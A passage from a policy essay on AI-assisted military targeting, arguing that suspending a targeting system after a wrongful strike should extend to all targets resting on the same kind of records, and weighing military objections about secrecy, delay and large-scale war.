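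Suspending the software might also leave the fault in place. If CENTCOM had switched off Maven after Minab and kept using the same database, planners could have repeated the mistake by hand. A pause should therefore cover all targets that rest on the same kind of record, whether or not AI proposed them. The main benefit of a possible pause may come before any strike, since a commander who could lose a valuable tool has a reason to fix old records. For a nuclear plant or a chlorine store, only this early benefit matters, because a pause after radioactive material or chlorine has escaped comes too late.

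### What the military could object

It is reasonable to keep some of this information secret, because an enemy that knew exactly which roofs a program mistakes for hospitals could hide weapons under them. But yearly error rates for broad classes of site would reveal much less, and auditors with security clearance can check the details without publishing them. An enemy would probably gain little in 2026 from learning whether AI had helped to select one parked car two years earlier.

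Delay is a serious objection when targets are mobile or troops are under fire, but rarely when the target is a building. Of the roughly 50 lawful targets that the hypothetical checker wrongly flags, only those that can move could be lost. A force could therefore apply the full check to every fixed site and a faster one to vehicles, with a separate warning if a vehicle is near a known hazard.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, raises a broader objection. He doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful against an opponent like China, where the pace and scale would be very different. His doubt is reasonable for checks that need a specialist to study each building for days. But the expected number of wrongful strikes grows in proportion to N, so a larger war needs a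 lower miss rate to keep the number of mistakes the same. Automatic comparisons and random samples can keep up with a longer target list far better than individual studies can.

Some evidence suggests that taking care to avoid civilian harm need not reduce military success. Crootof cites research on American special operations which found that the rate of successful missions rose as the rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so this does not prove that stricter checks caused the improvement. But it fits the simplest case, in which a missile that destroys a school because of an old record also fails to destroy anything of military use.
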